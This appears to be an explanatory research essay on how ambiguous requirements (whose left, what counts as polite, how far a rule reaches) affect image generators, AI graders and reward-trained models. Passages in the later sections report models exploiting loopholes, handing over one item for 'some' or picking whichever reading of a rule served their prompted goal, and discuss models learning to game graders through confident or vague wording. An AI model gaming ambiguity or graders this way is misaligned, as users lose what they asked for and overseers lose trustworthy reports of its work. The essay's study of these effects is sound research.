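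More recent evidence comes from models that draw pictures. In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts for the FoR-T2I benchmark. Both prompts in a pair describe the same layout, but one gives positions from the camera's viewpoint and the other gives at least one position relative to the way an object faces. An image counts as correct only if everything is in the right place and the reference objects face the right way.

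Across 22 image generators, mean accuracy was 26.5% on the camera prompts and 15.4% on the object prompts. Every generator did worse on the object prompts. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 had the best score on the object prompts, 44.3%, compared with 64.1% on the camera prompts. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 68.2% on the camera prompts and 38.2% on the object prompts.

The scores are low partly because many generators can't reliably draw an object facing a given direction. They were about equally bad at this with both kinds of prompt (35.7% and 34.3%), so it doesn't explain the gap. Accuracy on placement alone fell from 55.1% to 31.8%. The clearest evidence comes from sorting the left/right relations by where the object's own left or right ends up in the picture:

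| The object's own left or right is | Camera prompt | Object prompt |
|---|---|---|
| on the same side of the picture | 66.0% | 60.6% |
| nearer, further away or along another axis | 59.6% | 40.1% |
| on the opposite side of the picture | 68.5% | 18.8% |

When the two frames agree, describing the layout from the object's side hurts performance only slightly. When they conflict, most generators ignore the object's side. In 74.1% of the opposite-side images where the scoring program could find all the objects, the target was on the side of the picture that matched the word in the prompt. The program agreed with human judgements on 87.1% of a sample of 120 pairs, and errors at that rate couldn't produce a drop from 68.5% to 18.8%.

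The object prompts in this benchmark are unambiguous because they state their frame, so the results can't show what a generator learns from an ambiguous requirement. But they show that a developer who writes "on the dog's own left" may still get the picture's left. Gu and colleagues tried having a language model rewrite the prompts to spell out the position in the picture, and kept the new image only if a second model rated it better. In a smaller test with three generators, this raised accuracy on object prompts only from 25.0% to 29.2%.

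### The frame inside a scoring rule

A common way to check a spatial relation automatically is to find the two objects with a detector and compare their positions in the image. In its simplest form, with $u$ as the horizontal position of an object's centre, the rule for "the plant is to the left of the bench" is

$$u_{\text{plant}} < u_{\text{bench}}.$$

This formula implicitly uses the viewer's frame of reference. If someone turned the bench around in place, the bench's own left would be on the other side, but the rule would give the same result.

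Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GenSpace*, noticed that earlier benchmarks for image generators often default to the camera's perspective without defining it. In their own benchmark, each prompt about the relative position of objects specifies the viewpoint. GPT-4o's image generator scored 94.55 out of 100 on these prompts from the camera's viewpoint and 21.21 from an object's. Testing only the camera's viewpoint would therefore have overstated how well the generator handles left and right.

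Developers also train models using such measurements as rewards. *Talk2Move* (2026) trains a system to move objects within a picture on request. Its reward measures how far the object's centre has shifted, following the protocol of GenEval, a widely used benchmark, and uses estimated depth to reward movement forward or backward. If the request is "move the car forward" and the car is facing the left edge of the picture, a driver would expect it to move left, but a reward based on depth would favour moving it towards or away from the camera.

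*SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible system that turns any prompt into a list of constraints before checking the image. A constraint can specify objects, quantities, attributes, spatial relations and written text, but not a frame of reference. A vision-language model then judges each relation using the detected positions and other measurements, such as which way an object faces. The model may have enough information to work out an object's own left, but the constraint doesn't specify when to do so.

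Using an AI model as the grader doesn't remove the default either. Wang and colleagues compared several AI judges with people who had rated images as correct, partially correct or incorrect. GPT-4o matched the human ratings 83% of the time on camera-view prompts but only 42% on object-view prompts. For o3, a later OpenAI model, the figures were 92% and 45%. Newer judges may do better than these 2025 results, but a developer who had declared the object's frame and used one of these judges would have trained on many verdicts that didn't apply that frame.

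Rewards based on benchmark scores can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to frames. *Getting Space Right* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that image generators trained on GenEval-style prompts and scores keep improving on similar prompts but get worse on others, eventually falling below the original model. The paper attributes this to scoring that becomes unreliable in unfamiliar scenes, especially when one object hides part of another, and to training that starts with complex scenes before the model has learned the basics. The result is a reason to distrust these rewards, but it is not evidence that a hidden frame caused the decline.

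### Is a fixed convention harmless?

A defender of image coordinates could reply that a convention only has to be shared. If everyone knows that "left" means the left of the picture, nobody is misled, and the model never receives contradictory labels. This reply has considerable merit, since most of the English captions in Liu and colleagues' dataset already follow the convention. The convention also covers objects without a front, for which *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) recommends using only the observer's perspective.

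The convention is probably also easier to grade. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people choose the correct phrase for a speaker in a drawing. They were correct 93% of the time when the choice involved "mine" and "yours", and 83% with "this one" and "that one", which depend on how far the object is from the speaker. The study didn't test "left" and "right", but graders who have to imagine the scene from a bench's position might also make more mistakes.

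The assumption that everyone shares the convention is weak. The people who write prompts for an image generator haven't read the code that scored it in training, and some of them would use a different frame of reference even if they spoke the same language as the developers. People who follow the convention don't apply it to everything, either. Gu and colleagues give the example of a man who faces the viewer, holding a spoon in his right hand and chopsticks in his left. His left hand is on the right side of the picture, and hardly anyone would take "his left hand" to mean the hand on the picture's left, yet the generator put the chopsticks there. A reward that checked only image positions would penalise the correct picture and reward this one.

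A convention for pictures may also fail once a model has to act in a room. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) describes a waiter who has to understand both a guest's "the red wine on your right" and a bartender's "the beer on my right". According to research that Lee and colleagues cite, people instructing a robot prefer to describe things from the robot's point of view, to make the instructions easier for it to follow.

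These studies don't show that image-coordinate rewards gave models their default, because none of them trained the same model once with each frame and compared the results. Lee and colleagues suspect that the default arose earlier, because people who caption images online naturally describe them as they appear on a screen. But if a model already has this default when reinforcement learning begins, a reward with the same default gives it no reason to change.

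The defence works best when the developer writes the convention into the prompt, for example with "on the left side of the image", because the scoring rule then matches the wording. It works much less well when the reward is applied to prompts written by the public. If those prompts resemble the captions that Liu and colleagues collected, the reward would penalise the arrangement the writer meant in roughly one in nine left/right descriptions, and in about one in six of those that mention a person.

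## Tone and scope

A developer can list the frames of reference for "left" and "right" and let a program apply them. This is much harder for requirements about tone ("be polite", "be concise") and scope ("don't change the formatting", "avoid harm").

### What "polite" leaves out

Suppose a programmer submits some code and a reviewer replies, "This is wrong. It crashes on an empty list. Rewrite it." *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises a well-known theory by Brown and Levinson, on which the way people phrase a criticism or request depends on the power between them, their social distance and the size of the request. That summary suggests how three readers might take the comment:

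- A colleague who trades reviews with the author every day has equal status and can rewrite the function in ten minutes. The comment probably seems efficient.
- A beginner making a first contribution may need a whole weekend for the rewrite, and the reviewer can reject the work. The same words seem harsh.
- A customer who pays for the software and sent in the code as a favour doesn't know the reviewer at all, and would probably find the comment rude.

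Naming the audience still leaves two things open. One is the comparison class, meaning the other texts against which the reader measures this one, and the other is the threshold, or how well the text has to compare. Let $s_a(y)$ be how polite audience $a$ finds a text $y$, let $C$ be the comparison class, and let $t$ be the share of $C$ that a text has to equal or beat. One way to write "polite" is then

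$$P(x,f)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{|\{y\in C: s_a(y)\le s_a(x)\}|}{|C|}\ge t, \qquad f=(a,C,t).$$

Suppose the beginner finds the comment at least as polite as 60% of the project's other reviews, but only 5% of teachers' comments on homework. With $t=0.5$, the comment is polite for a code review but impolite for feedback to a student. With $t=0.7$, it is impolite by both comparisons.

"Warm" and "concise" work in much the same way. "Offensive" is more complicated because people often use it with the most sensitive reader in mind rather than the typical one. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) lists a dataset with separate labels for "offensive to you" and "offensive to anyone". As with "rude", penalising everything that offends anyone applies the every-frame policy to "not offensive".

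Checking for particular words still requires a frame. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts reviewed a language model's judgements about politeness. They agreed with it about "please" and "thank you", but thought it gave too much credit to hedges such as "maybe" and "could you". The model also took one speaker's "we" as a sign of solidarity, when the speaker meant an institution.

Groups can also agree on which phrases are more polite and still disagree about which are polite enough. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) found that British and American ratings of the same phrases were highly correlated but differed systematically. If two groups rank phrases in the same order but put the cut-off in different places, they will give opposite yes/no labels to every phrase between the two cut-offs.

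### Why graders disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of chatbot replies: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000. They counted a pair as diverging if people disagreed about which reply was better, and left out pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By this count, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 diverged. They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair:

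| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
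| Errors | Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the replies were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators asked which reply is better aren't told how long a good one should be, so each has to supply a standard.

These percentages are rough. Three of the researchers labelled 50 pairs from each dataset to check the categories, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Also, not every disagreement comes from a missing frame, since some people may have overlooked a factual mistake.

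Whatever the cause, the usual graders don't detect the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the MultiPref pairs, with ties allowed. It picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. They also tried standard reward models, treating a small gap between the scores of two replies as a sign of disagreement, but this worked slightly worse than guessing. Reward models they trained to predict a spread of scores for each reply did better, reaching about 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

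Some disagreement depends on who the graders are. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation between graders from systematic variation, which a model could learn. For example, a misclick is random, but a grader with a different standard of politeness will disagree with the others repeatedly.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, analysed answers to questions that specified part of the context. Raters rated from 1 to 5 how polite a statement would be in an email from a colleague, or how offensive it would be as a Reddit comment. The ratings still varied with age, gender and education, and most of all with age. Raters under 30 gave a comment that called women's studies "dumb" a 5 for offensiveness, while most of those aged 50 or over gave it a 1. Average differences can be much smaller. Men's mean offensiveness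 rating was 1.77 and women's was 1.58.

### Stating the audience or the criterion

If missing context causes disagreement, supplying that context should reduce it. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations* with questions such as "Is coffee good for you?". They added follow-up questions and answers about the user, for example that the user has hypertension, and asked three people to compare replies from two models. When both the models and the people had this context, agreement rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the pair of models. Only the largest rise, from 66% to 75%, was statistically significant. Agreement among AI judges rose by 3 to 11 points.

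Even the higher figures are low, because they measure the share of judgements that match the majority. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, or 63% if they chose at random between the two replies and a tie. The models in each pair ranked next to each other on a public leaderboard, so their replies may often have been about equally good.

Agreement can be far higher when the stated context bears directly on the difference between two replies. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that annotators often agree on only about 65% of preference pairs. They built a dataset in which the better reply changes with the context. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply covers nutrition and history, the other covers the food industry, and either can be better depending on the criterion.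 In a check on 100 samples, people picked the intended reply 97% of the time when given a one-sentence criterion and 95% when given a description of the user's situation. These figures are close to a best case, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples and the researchers designed them to be easy once the context was known.

Pitis and colleagues also show mathematically what stating the context can and can't fix. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two replies in the actual context $c$. Let $\hat\Delta$ be a reward model's estimate of that difference, and $\hat c$ the context that it assumes. Then

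$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The term $|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|$ is the error the model would make even if it assumed the right context, and $|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$ is the error from assuming the wrong one. Telling the model the context removes only the second error. For example, a grader who knows that the reader is a beginner can still misjudge what beginners find harsh.

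Real comparisons show a similar pattern. For *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 10,794 comparisons on creative and everyday topics. Users had picked a winner in 79%, but when two annotators reviewed 50 of the comparisons, they found both replies acceptable in more than 92% of cases. Seven existing reward models, given no stated criterion, predicted the users' choices with an average accuracy of between 60% and 69%. A small reward model that Jia and colleagues trained to apply a stated criterion reached about 95%.

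That jump is larger than a developer could expect. GPT-4o wrote each criterion after seeing both replies, as a possible reason for preferring one of them. A developer has to write a criterion such as "be concise" before seeing any replies, and it will often give no reason to prefer one reply over another.

The choice of criterion can also greatly change how models rank. When Jia and colleagues ranked 12 language models by how detailed their answers were, DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last. Ranking them by conciseness reversed the two. General-purpose judges didn't fully apply the criterion they received. On one test set, GPT-4.1 was right 95.7% of the time when the criterion favoured the original user's choice and 89.3% when it favoured the other reply. Jia and colleagues attribute gaps like this to a bias towards what most people prefer.

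A written criterion may still leave a threshold undefined. *Autorubric* reports a check that used written definitions of each criterion in a second round of annotation. The new labels matched the old ones well on whether a reply sounded natural (a kappa of 0.87), but much less well on whether its length was right (0.51), especially at the line between "just right" and "too brief". *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes a similar problem with images of guide canes, in which annotators disagreed about whether a pattern was "too decorative".

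The criterion also has to be the right one, because a bad rubric can make graders consistent about something nobody wanted. For *RubricBench* (2026), two people used rubrics to compare replies to 100 tasks. They were 92% accurate with rubrics written by people and 61% accurate with rubrics from Google's Gemini.

### Three kinds of scope

Grammatical scope concerns what words like "not" and "every" cover. "Block the release if all the tests did not pass" has two readings:

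$$\forall t\;\neg\,\text{pass}(t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \neg\,\forall t\;\text{pass}(t)$$

The formula on the left means that every test failed, and the one on the right means that at least one did. With ten tests, the two readings give the same answer if all ten pass or all ten fail, and different answers for every result in between. A coding agent that goes ahead with the release after seven passes has therefore followed one reading and violated the other.

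An instruction's scope is what it covers and for how long. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in one file and adds, "Don't change the formatting." Every word may be clear, but no word specifies which files the instruction covers or how long it lasts, just as no word in "It's raining" specifies where. The instruction could apply to that file or to every file, and to this task only or to later ones too, which gives four possible readings.

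A rule's scope is the set of cases it covers. "Avoid harm" might cover only physical harm, or it might also cover harm to someone's reputation. The constitutions that some companies write for their models contain many rules that can be read broadly or narrowly.

| Requirement | What the model does | Acceptable if it means | Unacceptable if it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the release if all the tests did not pass | Releases after 7 of 10 tests pass | every test failed | at least one test failed |
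| Don't change the formatting | Reformats a second file while fixing the first | this file | all files |
| Don't change the formatting | Reformats the first file during a later task | this turn | every turn |
| Avoid harm | Writes an accurate article about a mayor who took bribes | physical harm | physical or reputational harm |

The kinds of ambiguity differ in how easily a developer can repair them. "Block the release if any test fails" has only one sensible reading. The formatting order needs two additions, one about files and one about time. "Harm" is harder to repair, because a list of harms covers only the cases its writer thought of, and users will bring others, such as financial loss or hurt feelings. Some disputes over "harm" are also disagreements about values.

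An AI grader can need a rubric even when an instruction's scope is explicit. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test whether models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In one, a developer tells the model that it is HaikuBot and must give a single haiku in each response, no matter what. The user then asks for three haikus to choose from. Under the prompt's short rubric, the AI grader accepts only a single haiku. Guo and Wolfe say the Model Spec should be enough for grading in theory, but that adding a rubric to each prompt makes the grading more accurate.

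To check the rubrics, people labelled sample responses as compliant or not. When a rubric's verdict didn't match their label, the team sensibly looked for an error in the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it or the label. But if a clause has two reasonable readings, the verdict and the label may differ even if none of the three contains an error.

### Which reading do models choose?

*Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (Kamath, Schuster and colleagues, 2024) directly compares how models and people interpret grammatical scope. It uses sentences such as "every conference attendee ate a Big Mac", which could in principle describe one shared burger. Models and people chose between two statements, each of which fitted only one reading. On 153 sentences, people picked the reading that most others preferred 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 98% of the time. GPT-4 still scored 75% when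 the researchers removed the sentence and left only the two statements, so much of its success came from knowing which situation was more likely. On a larger set of 837 sentences, it scored 96%.

A model could pick the popular reading without registering that there is another. To test for this, Kamath and colleagues used sentences without a strong favourite, such as "Bachi usually meets two professors". One continuation, $F_1$, fits only if they are the same two professors each time, and another, $F_2$, fits only if they can vary. The researchers compared the ambiguous sentence $S$ with a similar sentence $S_c$ that allows only $F_1$:

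$$\alpha=\log\frac{P(F_1\mid S_c)}{P(F_2\mid S_c)}-\log\frac{P(F_1\mid S)}{P(F_2\mid S)}$$

A positive $\alpha$ means the model assigns $F_2$ a relatively higher probability after the ambiguous sentence, as it should. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3.5, had a positive score for all 29 sentences in the first set and 90% of the 110 in a larger set.

Models do worse when asked directly about the possible readings. GPT-4 got only 64% on true-or-false questions about what ambiguous sentences could mean. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) tested open models on 900 ambiguous sentences and found that they often missed the alternative meaning. When told to look for ambiguity, they came up with far-fetched meanings. These models are no longer current, but the gap matters to a developer who wants a model to list frames, because a model that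 interprets everyday language well may still produce a poor list.

Preferred readings also vary with word order and language. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) compares language models with human data in which English speakers accepted readings that go against word order more readily than Chinese speakers did. Most of the seven small, older models in the study matched people on "every child climbed a tree". On "a child climbed every tree", most leaned towards a different child for each tree, while people preferred a single child. Translating a requirement may therefore change which readings are available.

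A model that knows the intended reading may not act on it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many items (such as gold rings) as possible while complying with the user, who then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials. In a separate multiple-choice test, it always answered that the user wanted more than one.

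Choi and colleagues also used rules of the form "A and B or C", without commas. Suppose a tax rule covers anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity". An unmarried donor in New York is covered if the rule means "(Texas and married) or donor", but not if it means "Texas and (married or donor)". Some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to choose whichever reading served the goal in their prompt. This is closer to specification gaming than to an honest disagreement about meaning, but the ambiguity made it possible.

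*MisleadQA* (2026) asked six open models whether a passage applied to a question. When the passage's scope didn't cover the question, the models still called it applicable in 401 of 1,200 judgements. The worst model made this mistake with 109 of 200 passages and the best with six. These passages had a correct answer, so the mistakes weren't contested readings. The results suggest that some automated graders would also apply a rule to cases outside its scope.

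### Does context settle the matter anyway?

Contested cases of tone and scope may be rare, since people handle both all day without writing definitions. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models, and it called only 1.9% ambiguous in the sense of having several interpretations. The 90% agreement in Kamath and colleagues' study also suggests that listeners usually reach the same interpretation.

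But that agreement comes from sentences chosen because they had a clearly preferred reading. Kamath and colleagues dropped sentences on which people disagreed too much. The final check for the larger set reduced the number of sentences by about a fifth, from 1,062 to 837.

The 1.9% figure is about understanding a question, which is easier than judging an answer. "Is coffee good for you?" is easy to understand, but whether a reply is good depends on who is asking. In the same analysis, 76% of the queries were open-ended, 19% were subjective and 18% lacked essential information, with some queries in more than one group. Three language models all classified 1,881 of the queries, just over half, as needing more context.

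The grader also needs context. The customer in the code-review example knows that they are a customer, but a grader who sees only the comment and the criterion "the reply is polite" doesn't know that. Rubric writers who make every item self-contained can remove the information that would have resolved the ambiguity.

Expert graders often disagree too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance, and they agreed more about law than about the arts. Some of the disagreements on the other 42% must be mistakes or near-ties. By a stricter measure, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators had strong, opposing preferences on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% of those in HelpSteer2.

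The objection is therefore fairly convincing for grammatical scope, where most sentences have one sensible reading in context. It is much weaker for tone and style, which account for many of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues found. Agreement about what a sentence means is poor evidence either way about how far an order or rule reaches, because two people can parse "don't change the formatting" identically and still disagree about whether it applies to the second file.

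## What a penalty teaches when graders read the requirement differently

If graders disagree about whether "don't change the formatting" covers the second file, a coding agent that reformats it will lose reward on some occasions and not on others. The argument that such penalties teach a model something its developer didn't mean has four premises:

1. Some of the outputs that graders judge are contested cases.
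2. Graders apply different frames to these cases, or all apply the same frame without saying so.
3. The model receives the verdict but not the frame.
4. Training therefore fits the model to whatever predicts the verdict.

If this is true, the graders' habits determine what the model learns about contested cases, and the developer's intention affects it only if the graders share that intention.

### How well the premises hold up

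For some requirements, contested cases may be too rare to matter. If they make up 2% of a model's work, getting them all wrong lowers accuracy by only two points. Those errors are more worrying when they fall mostly on one group of users, such as speakers of a dialect in which "in front of" has a different default meaning. Careless grading may explain some disputes, but most of the disputed captions that Liu and colleagues examined were ambiguous, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises other research that suggests the same.

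A single AI grader may always read a requirement the same way. Its verdicts are then consistent, but, as with image coordinates, the convention it follows may not be the one the developer meant. Adding more AI graders may not reveal this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges make such correlated errors that together they are worth about two independent votes.

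The model isn't given the frame directly, but it can sometimes infer it from the input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects graders' feedback but isn't an input to the model that learns from it. One of its examples is graders who interpret the labelling instructions differently. But a frame is hidden only if the input gives no clue to it. If graders always use a person's own left for people and the viewer's left for balls, a model can learn that pattern from the photographs without anyone explaining it. Some uncertainty about the frame usually remains after the model has used every clue, and the calculations below apply to that remaining uncertainty.

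A language model already knows a lot about how people use words before this training starts, so it may learn the intended meaning even if the graders' verdicts are inconsistent. This is plausible when training is brief or when several explanations fit the verdicts equally well, but much less so when a long training run keeps rewarding a different reading.

### From a split vote to near certainty

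Suppose, for illustration, that a fraction $p=0.85$ of graders take "left" to mean the viewer's left (reading A) and the rest take it to mean the bench's left (reading B). Each contested output goes to a grader chosen at random.

Take a classifier first, trained with cross-entropy to say whether a caption is true. If it gives probability $q$ to "true" for a caption that is correct under A and incorrect under B, its average loss is

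$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

The average cross-entropy loss is smallest when the classifier's probability for the majority label, $q$, equals the share of graders who chose it, $p$, so the classifier ends up at 0.85. Raising its confidence to 0.99 would increase the average loss from 0.42 to 0.70. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning to argue that models trained only with cross-entropy tend to be calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right. The classifier learns that 15% of graders disagree with the majority, but it doesn't learn why.

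Reinforcement learning works differently. Let an answer earn +1 if the grader calls it right and −1 if the grader calls it wrong. On average,

$$R(A)=0.85-0.15=0.70 \qquad R(B)=0.15-0.85=-0.70.$$

A model that gives answer A with probability $\pi$ earns an average reward of $1.4\pi-0.7$. This is highest at $\pi=1$, so giving B some of the time lowers the average. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving A 100% of the time, even though a classifier trained on the same graders' judgements would assign A a probability of 85%.

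Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities, and multiply it by a weight $\beta$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy under this penalty. If the starting model gives output $y$ probability $\pi_0(y)$, the best policy is

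$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of A over B therefore become

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\exp\left(\frac{0.70+0.70}{0.1}\right)=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,e^{14},$$

and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. A model that started out 99% in favour of B would end up favouring A by about 12,000 to 1. With rewards of 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, the gap between the readings is half as large and the factor falls to $e^7$, or about 1,100, which is still enough to turn even odds into near certainty.

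The result depends heavily on $\beta$. For a model that starts with even odds, the formula gives these final probabilities of A:

| Graders using A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 69% | 83% | 99.97% |
| 85% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

When $\beta=1$, the model roughly reproduces the graders' split. When $\beta=0.1$, a 55% majority among graders becomes 88% of the model's outputs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a weak penalty, the best policy itself is concentrated on few outputs, so better optimisation won't restore the variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same mathematics that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because every output keeps some probability. That is correct, but one in 1.2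 million is of little use to someone who meant the bench's left. These figures describe the policy that training moves towards, and a short run may stop well before reaching it.

If graders split exactly in half, both readings earn 0 on average and the formula leaves the starting odds unchanged. Without a KL penalty, the starting odds may decide which reading wins. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that training pushes on each answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. So when two answers earn equal reward, the more common one becomes even more common relative to the other while the model still gives some worse answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of GRPO in which, of several equally good answers, the one most common at the start eventually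 becomes the only answer given. An image generator that starts out using the viewer's frame could keep using it for this reason, even if graders had no preference.

### When asking pays

A model could also ask "Whose left do you mean?" If asking earns 0 and A earns 0.70, as under the rewards above, training with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of A over asking by $e^7$.

A bigger penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs $L$, asking beats A when

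$$p-(1-p)L<0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad L>\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx 5.7.$$

At $L=6$, asking is better by only 0.05, which multiplies its odds by about 1.6. At $L=9$, it is better by 0.50, which multiplies its odds by about 148.

Kalai and colleagues use the same formula to set the penalty from a chosen confidence threshold. They propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. A 90% threshold gives a penalty of 9 points. They also prove that if mistakes and "I don't know" both earn 0 and right answers earn 1, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about how the grader will mark each answer. This result covers a model that knows "left" is ambiguous but doesn't know which grader it will get.

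The threshold of 5.7 holds only if graders give a question a neutral score. A grader who has only thought of the viewer's left will see no reason for the question and may mark it as a failure to answer. If asking scores −1, the threshold rises to about 12.3. Graders who miss the ambiguity can therefore make it harder for a model to learn to ask.

### What group comparison adds

GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Suppose a model describes the bench photograph eight times and always puts the plant on the viewer's left, though it words each description differently. Eight different graders each mark one description. The most likely result, with a probability of 38%, is that seven descriptions earn 1 and one earns 0. The average is then 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the advantages are

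$$\frac{1-0.875}{0.33}\approx+0.38 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.875}{0.33}\approx-2.65.$$

The pushes would cancel if the eight descriptions were worded identically, because seven times 0.38 is about 2.65, but the wording differs. Perhaps the one that failed said "to the left-hand side" and the others said "on the left". All eight agree about where the plant is, so the update can only change how the model words its answer. It pushes "to the left-hand side" down seven times as hard as it pushes each of the other descriptions up. The chance that all eight pass is $0.85^8$, or 27%, so almost three-quarters of such groups would produce a push that has nothing to do with the plant's position.

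These pushes should cancel out over many groups if the graders' frames are unrelated to the wording, but in the meantime they may make correct answers less likely too. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes how penalising incorrect answers in GRPO can do this. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the effect grows when the model represents the correct and incorrect answers in similar ways. In the bench example, the answer graded incorrect differs from those graded correct only in phrasing, so the model probably represents them very similarly.

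The problem disappears if one grader marks all eight descriptions, because every advantage is then zero. This fits experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise, in which flipping the scores of single answers did more harm than flipping those of whole groups.

### Four wrong lessons

Together, these calculations suggest four things a model might learn instead of what the developer meant. Not every kind of training would teach all four.

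The model might adopt the majority reading, A, for every request, which is often a sensible guess. If users split 85 to 15 like the graders, a model that always gives A satisfies 85% of them, while one that gives A 85% of the time satisfies only about 75% ($0.85^2+0.15^2$). But the majority reading can be wrong when a user supplies a clue. Someone who asks a robot to put a cup "on your left" has specified whose left it is, but the rewards on ambiguous requests gave the model no practice at noticing such clues. The calculations cover only ambiguous requests, so experiments are needed to find out whether the habit spreads to clear ones.

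The model might hedge or avoid the subject. "The plant is beside the bench" is true from either side, so a grader who checks only for truth always gives it +1, compared with an average of 0.70 for "left". With $\beta=0.1$, this gap of 0.30 multiplies the odds of the vaguer answer by about 20. Similarly, a coding agent might never edit a second file, even when fixing the bug requires it. Rewarding useful detail as well would weaken this incentive. Raising the penalty for mistakes to encourage the model to ask questions would strengthen it, because vague answers also avoid that penalty.

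Shortcuts are harder to spot. Suppose two teams label equal numbers of photographs. The first labels outdoor scenes and always uses the viewer's frame, while the second labels indoor scenes and uses it 70% of the time. The overall figure is still 85%, but a classifier can reduce its average loss from 0.42 to 0.31 by checking whether the photograph was taken indoors. It has learned to predict which team labelled the photograph, though the setting has no bearing on what "left" means. A reward-trained model would still choose A for both settings, since A has the majority in each, and would switch only if most of the second team's labels used the bench's frame.

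The feature can also be in the model's own answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls grading errors systematic when they depend on the question and the answer, for instance on whether the answer contains a particular keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid such errors. If graders tend to accept whichever frame a confident answer uses, a model could score higher by sounding confident. Some shortcuts would be welcome, though. If answers that say "from the viewer's side" pass more often because they leave nothing to dispute, a model that learns to add the phrase also gives clearer answers.

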